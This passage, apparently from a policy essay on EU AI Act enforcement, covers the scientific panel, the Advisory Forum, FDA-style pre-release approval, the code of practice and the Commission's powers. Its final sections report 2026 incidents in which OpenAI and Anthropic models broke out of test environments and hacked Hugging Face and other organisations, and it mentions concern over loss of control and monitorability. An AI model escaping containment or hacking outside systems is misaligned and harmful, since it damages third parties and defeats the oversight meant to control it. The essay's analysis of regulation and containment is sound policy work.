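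Kai Zenner, who works for Axel Voss in the European Parliament, called the panel one of Europe's "most influential digital governance bodies" in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Its main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the Office about a model. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority and must set out the facts and reasons behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can respond by demanding information, evaluating the model or placing it under the stricter rules for systemic risk.

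An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, however, and the panel can't demand anything from a company directly. If it needs documents, a third of its members must back a request to the Office, which can refuse. Unless the Office shares its access, the experts face the same lack of information Dunlop complained about. They can still raise an alert based on public evidence, which may be enough to justify suspicion.

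The Commission also appointed the panel late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was counting on qualified alerts from the panel to help it monitor models during the year before its full enforcement powers began. But it didn't appoint the 60 experts until 1 June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was nobody to send an alert.

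The European Commission lists strong members for the panel, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair, and Dunlop's former co-author Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair. The list, which the Commission last updated in November 2026, also names Alessandro Abate, the Office's chief scientific adviser. If he is still a member, the panel that is meant to warn the Office from outside includes one of the Office's own advisers.

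On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. An outsider can hardly judge these problems without a developer's records, so handling them will show how much information the Office is willing to obtain and share.

### A public voice in the Advisory Forum

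Dunlop didn't want experts to decide everything. Technical tests can show what a model does, but people may disagree about which risks are worth taking. He admired the FDA's use of patient representatives in approving products and hoped the Office's Advisory Forum could play a similar role.

The briefing proposed that the Office consult a citizens' assembly within the Forum on the release of large models, changes to the list of high-risk uses, and secondary legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken part in "alignment assemblies", which gather public opinion on questions such as when to release a model. Dunlop thought these experiments were valuable but wanted a regulator to oversee them. He also told the European AI & Society Fund that participation should involve careful deliberation and have some effect on decisions.

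The European Commission appointed the Forum on the same day as the panel, also for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Its members bring in the views of industry, civil society and academia. This is useful, but Dunlop had in mind a body of ordinary citizens who have had time to study a question, rather than organisations with a stake in AI. The Act lets the Forum create sub-groups, so it could still add a citizens' assembly without a new law.

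The Ada Lovelace Institute's UK report warned that many civil society groups can't afford to take part in regulation, and that some of those that can afford it depend on funding from large companies. It gave the example of Open Banking, a British scheme for sharing bank data, which won praise for appointing civil society experts but drew criticism for not funding their participation.

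## Approval before release, the code of practice and enforcement

Outside testers and expert panels can tell a regulator what a model does, but someone still has to decide whether the company may release it. In "Safe before sale", Dunlop and Merlin Stein wanted a regulator to make that decision and the developer to prove first that its model was safe.

In their Ada Lovelace Institute paper, Stein and Dunlop studied how well the FDA's methods would suit AI. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts from industry, universities, think tanks and government. They asked when approval before sale reduces the risks of drugs and medical software, and how the same methods might apply to foundation models. They didn't try to establish whether the FDA's approach is the best one available, and they left open whether AI needs a new agency. Literature reviews and interviews can show what an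 approval system for AI might contain, but they can't show that it would prevent harm.

Stein and Dunlop compared foundation models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk class, and judged the models to be at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. The US Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale in 1938, a year after an untested solvent in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Stein and Dunlop cited this history in arguing that AI regulators should get their powers before a comparable disaster.

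### How an approval gate would work

An approval gate is a point in a product's development that the developer can't pass until the regulator accepts its evidence. Stein and Dunlop illustrated this with hypothetical software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. The developer agrees a study design with the FDA, tries the software on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, and aims to show 98% accuracy. FDA staff examine the results and can ask for more evidence or consult a committee before they approve or reject the software. After approval, the FDA reviews a sample of patient data every six months and can issue a recall if problems appear.

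An approval requirement works best after a risk has become visible but before it can spread. For foundation models, Stein and Dunlop placed this requirement just before the developer makes the model widely available.

Suppose a company plans to train a model that writes software and answers medical questions. It notifies the regulator before training starts, documents its data, and agrees with the regulator on what the tests should measure. Outside auditors then try to make the model misbehave, and a small group of users tries it under supervision. The company submits all the results.

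Suppose the auditors found that the model sometimes writes working code for cyberattacks, and the company replies that a filter will catch it. The burden of proof is on the company, so the model stays off the market until the company shows that the filter works. If the regulator then approves the model, a hospital that wants to use it to allocate doctors' time might need a second approval from the medical regulator, because some risks depend on the setting. If attackers later get around the filter, the company and any site hosting the model would have to restrict, suspend or retire it.

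The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the model goes on sale if the regulator has to prove danger but is held back if the developer has to prove safety. Putting the burden on developers also gives them a reason to share what they know. A former FDA chief counsel told Stein and Dunlop that under such a system "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology".

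It is hard to decide what counts as proof of safety. Stein and Dunlop accepted that AI had no agreed safety benchmarks, so they wanted the approval process to start with lighter requirements, strong transparency rules and exploratory evidence. As standards emerged, the regulator would set firmer thresholds through binding guidance that it could update without new legislation. This is realistic, but the approval process would be weakest in its first years. A regulator without a clear threshold for approval would find it hard to defend a refusal in court.

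### The limits Stein and Dunlop conceded

A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. Stein and Dunlop suggested lighter requirements for small AI companies with fewer users, along with help to comply. But the number of users is a poor guide to some dangers. One person with a capable enough model could carry out a serious cyberattack, so lighter requirements would also have to depend on what the model can do.

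The FDA mostly checks whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use, and it can miss harms that come from wider inequalities. Stein and Dunlop gave the example of medical software that misjudged Black patients' needs because it relied on past healthcare spending. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, which has no single stated use. They proposed new exploratory tests and more monitoring after release. These proposals are sensible, but they imply that a model could be approved with some of its most important risks undiscovered.

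The FDA's own record helps explain Stein and Dunlop's worry about regulatory capture. About a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, according to the paper, although the article cited for this appears to date from 2008. The consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the firm to help sell opioids. Stein and Dunlop hoped independent experts and public participation would counter this kind of influence.

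The FDA has a faster route for devices that resemble ones already on the market, and reviews have found that after several generations, devices can be very different from the one it first approved. This is another weakness that could be especially serious for AI, because companies update their models far more often than most manufacturers redesign a device. The exemption for similar models in the EU's code of practice carries the same risk.

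### Does the medical comparison hold?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that the FDA's system would transfer easily to AI. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist whose history of the FDA Stein and Dunlop had used. He and Ezell defined approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage.

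They agreed with Stein and Dunlop about incentives. A company tests more when a regulator can veto its product. A drug company also has reason to behave well because much of its future profit depends on products the regulator hasn't approved yet, and the same could easily be true of an AI company that depends on its next model.

But the system works for medicines under conditions that AI may not meet. The regulator knows which molecule it is judging and who makes it, and a company can't easily hide its trials. Most of what can go wrong is also familiar. Researchers have established ways to measure liver damage, for example, and can estimate how likely a drug is to cause it. Carpenter and Ezell saw four areas where AI fits badly:

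- It is hard to define the product.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms.
- The risks may spread from one place to another.
- Many different companies and users share in building and using a model.

Stein and Dunlop had already answered the last point well by proposing separate duties for developers, hosting sites and businesses that build on a model, with a second approval gate at the point of use in critical areas. They only partly answered the second point. An approval gate that begins with exploratory evidence lets a regulator learn about unfamiliar harms, but it doesn't settle how much uncertainty the regulator should accept.

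To address spreading risks, they proposed releasing models gradually and withdrawing them if necessary. That could work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not for one that people have downloaded.

They said least about the first problem. Their 16 recommendations include documenting foreseeable changes to a model, but none explains when an updated model counts as a new product and needs fresh approval. An approval law would need a rule for this from the start. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval, and they thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make it more workable. This is close to Stein and Dunlop's plan to tighten approval requirements over time, but Stein and Dunlop would have the regulator learn by running an approval system, while Carpenter and Ezell put more weight on learning before anyone builds one.

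### The code of practice

The AI Act instead gave providers of general-purpose models broad legal duties and left much of the detail to a code of practice. Dunlop told the European AI & Society Fund in early 2024 that the code looked likely to be an "industry-led voluntary code", which he thought would do little to hold companies to account. He wanted all relevant groups to help write it, and he wanted the EU to make the results binding through secondary legislation, the more detailed rules the Commission adopts under an existing law.

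He was mostly wrong about who would lead the drafting. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair it, and around 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. Model providers had more access than most because they also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

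Dunlop was right that the code of practice would be voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The 2024 AI Act allowed the Commission to give a code general validity across the EU, which would have come close to what Dunlop wanted, but the Commission endorsed this one as a voluntary tool. Signing was still optional in December 2026. Providers that did not sign could meet the requirements of the code's three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

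Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate another adequate way of complying, which puts some of the burden of proof on the provider, as Dunlop wanted. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, but the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The main test of Dunlop's warning about commercial pressure will come when a signatory wants to drop an expensive commitment, such as an outside assessment that would delay a release. The company could leave the code and argue that a cheaper method is adequate. The Office could reject that argument, but the company could sell its model during the dispute.

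### What the Commission can do instead

The AI Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to get the Commission's permission before release, though they must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can evaluate models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but providers don't have to wait for it to do so.

Most of the other powers that Stein and Dunlop wanted do have a counterpart in the Act:

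| Stein and Dunlop's proposal | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| Approval before release | No equivalent |
| Power to demand evidence | Article 91: requests for documents and information |
| Inspections and direct evaluation | Article 92: evaluations, with access to the model |
| Power to restrict, suspend or retire a model | Article 93: measures to reduce risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Penalties | Article 101: fines, including for withholding information or access |
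| Binding guidance that the regulator can update | A voluntary code and non-binding guidelines |

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with €20bn in turnover, the limit would be €600m. That is large enough to matter, but a company in a close race might still risk a fine to release a model early. Losing access to the EU market would be a stronger deterrent.

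The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

The rules on access are unusually strong. Besides source code, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging so the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

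The European Commission has something close to a power to hold back a release. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

This is still very different from Stein and Dunlop's gate, because the release goes ahead unless the Commission notices the danger and builds a case. Many of the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the market, so the Commission may also struggle to show that a provider has broken the Act before then. A company could also challenge the power itself. The regulation rests on two articles that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a court might ask whether those cover a ban on release. The Commission lost the DSA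 fee case over its choice of legal act.

The procedure is slower in ordinary cases. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

Under the 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems that the Office alone supervises must report serious incidents directly to it, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that in October the Commission was also working on a draft procedure for fining platform and model operators, with a similar five-year time limit.

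Slow progress by member states was a practical reason to give the Office more of this work. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. This supports Dunlop's early worry about relying on national regulators. But the same amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, so the Office is now responsible for many duties that don't yet apply.

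### The first cases

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found its earlier approach very cooperative. The Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and it asked extra questions of providers whose models pose systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

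By then it had a more serious problem. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as McNeil reported. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Dunlop had hoped early reporting would close this gap in knowledge.

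In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging that the documents they had shared voluntarily weren't enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised reporting by Euronews. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission was seeking further details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also reported that it wanted to know whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

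The Commission had no formal case open by 6 December. It was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Four months into its new powers, the Office had been quick to use the mildest of them but hadn't publicly ordered a company to change or withdraw a model.

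The AI Office may not be able to punish these breaches. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it covers models that escape a test. One possible way round this, which Stanciuc described, is to treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned whether the Act applies that broadly.

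An approval gate just before release wouldn't have solved this problem, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The FDA steps in earlier, and must accept a company's trial plan before the company tries a risky new drug or device on people. The closest equivalent for AI would be a check on how a company contains a powerful model before it tests the model's ability to hack. The gate Stein and Dunlop described in most detail would have come too late, but their scheme has room for this earlier check. They wanted regulators to hear about large training runs in advance, and they left the exact position of the gates open.
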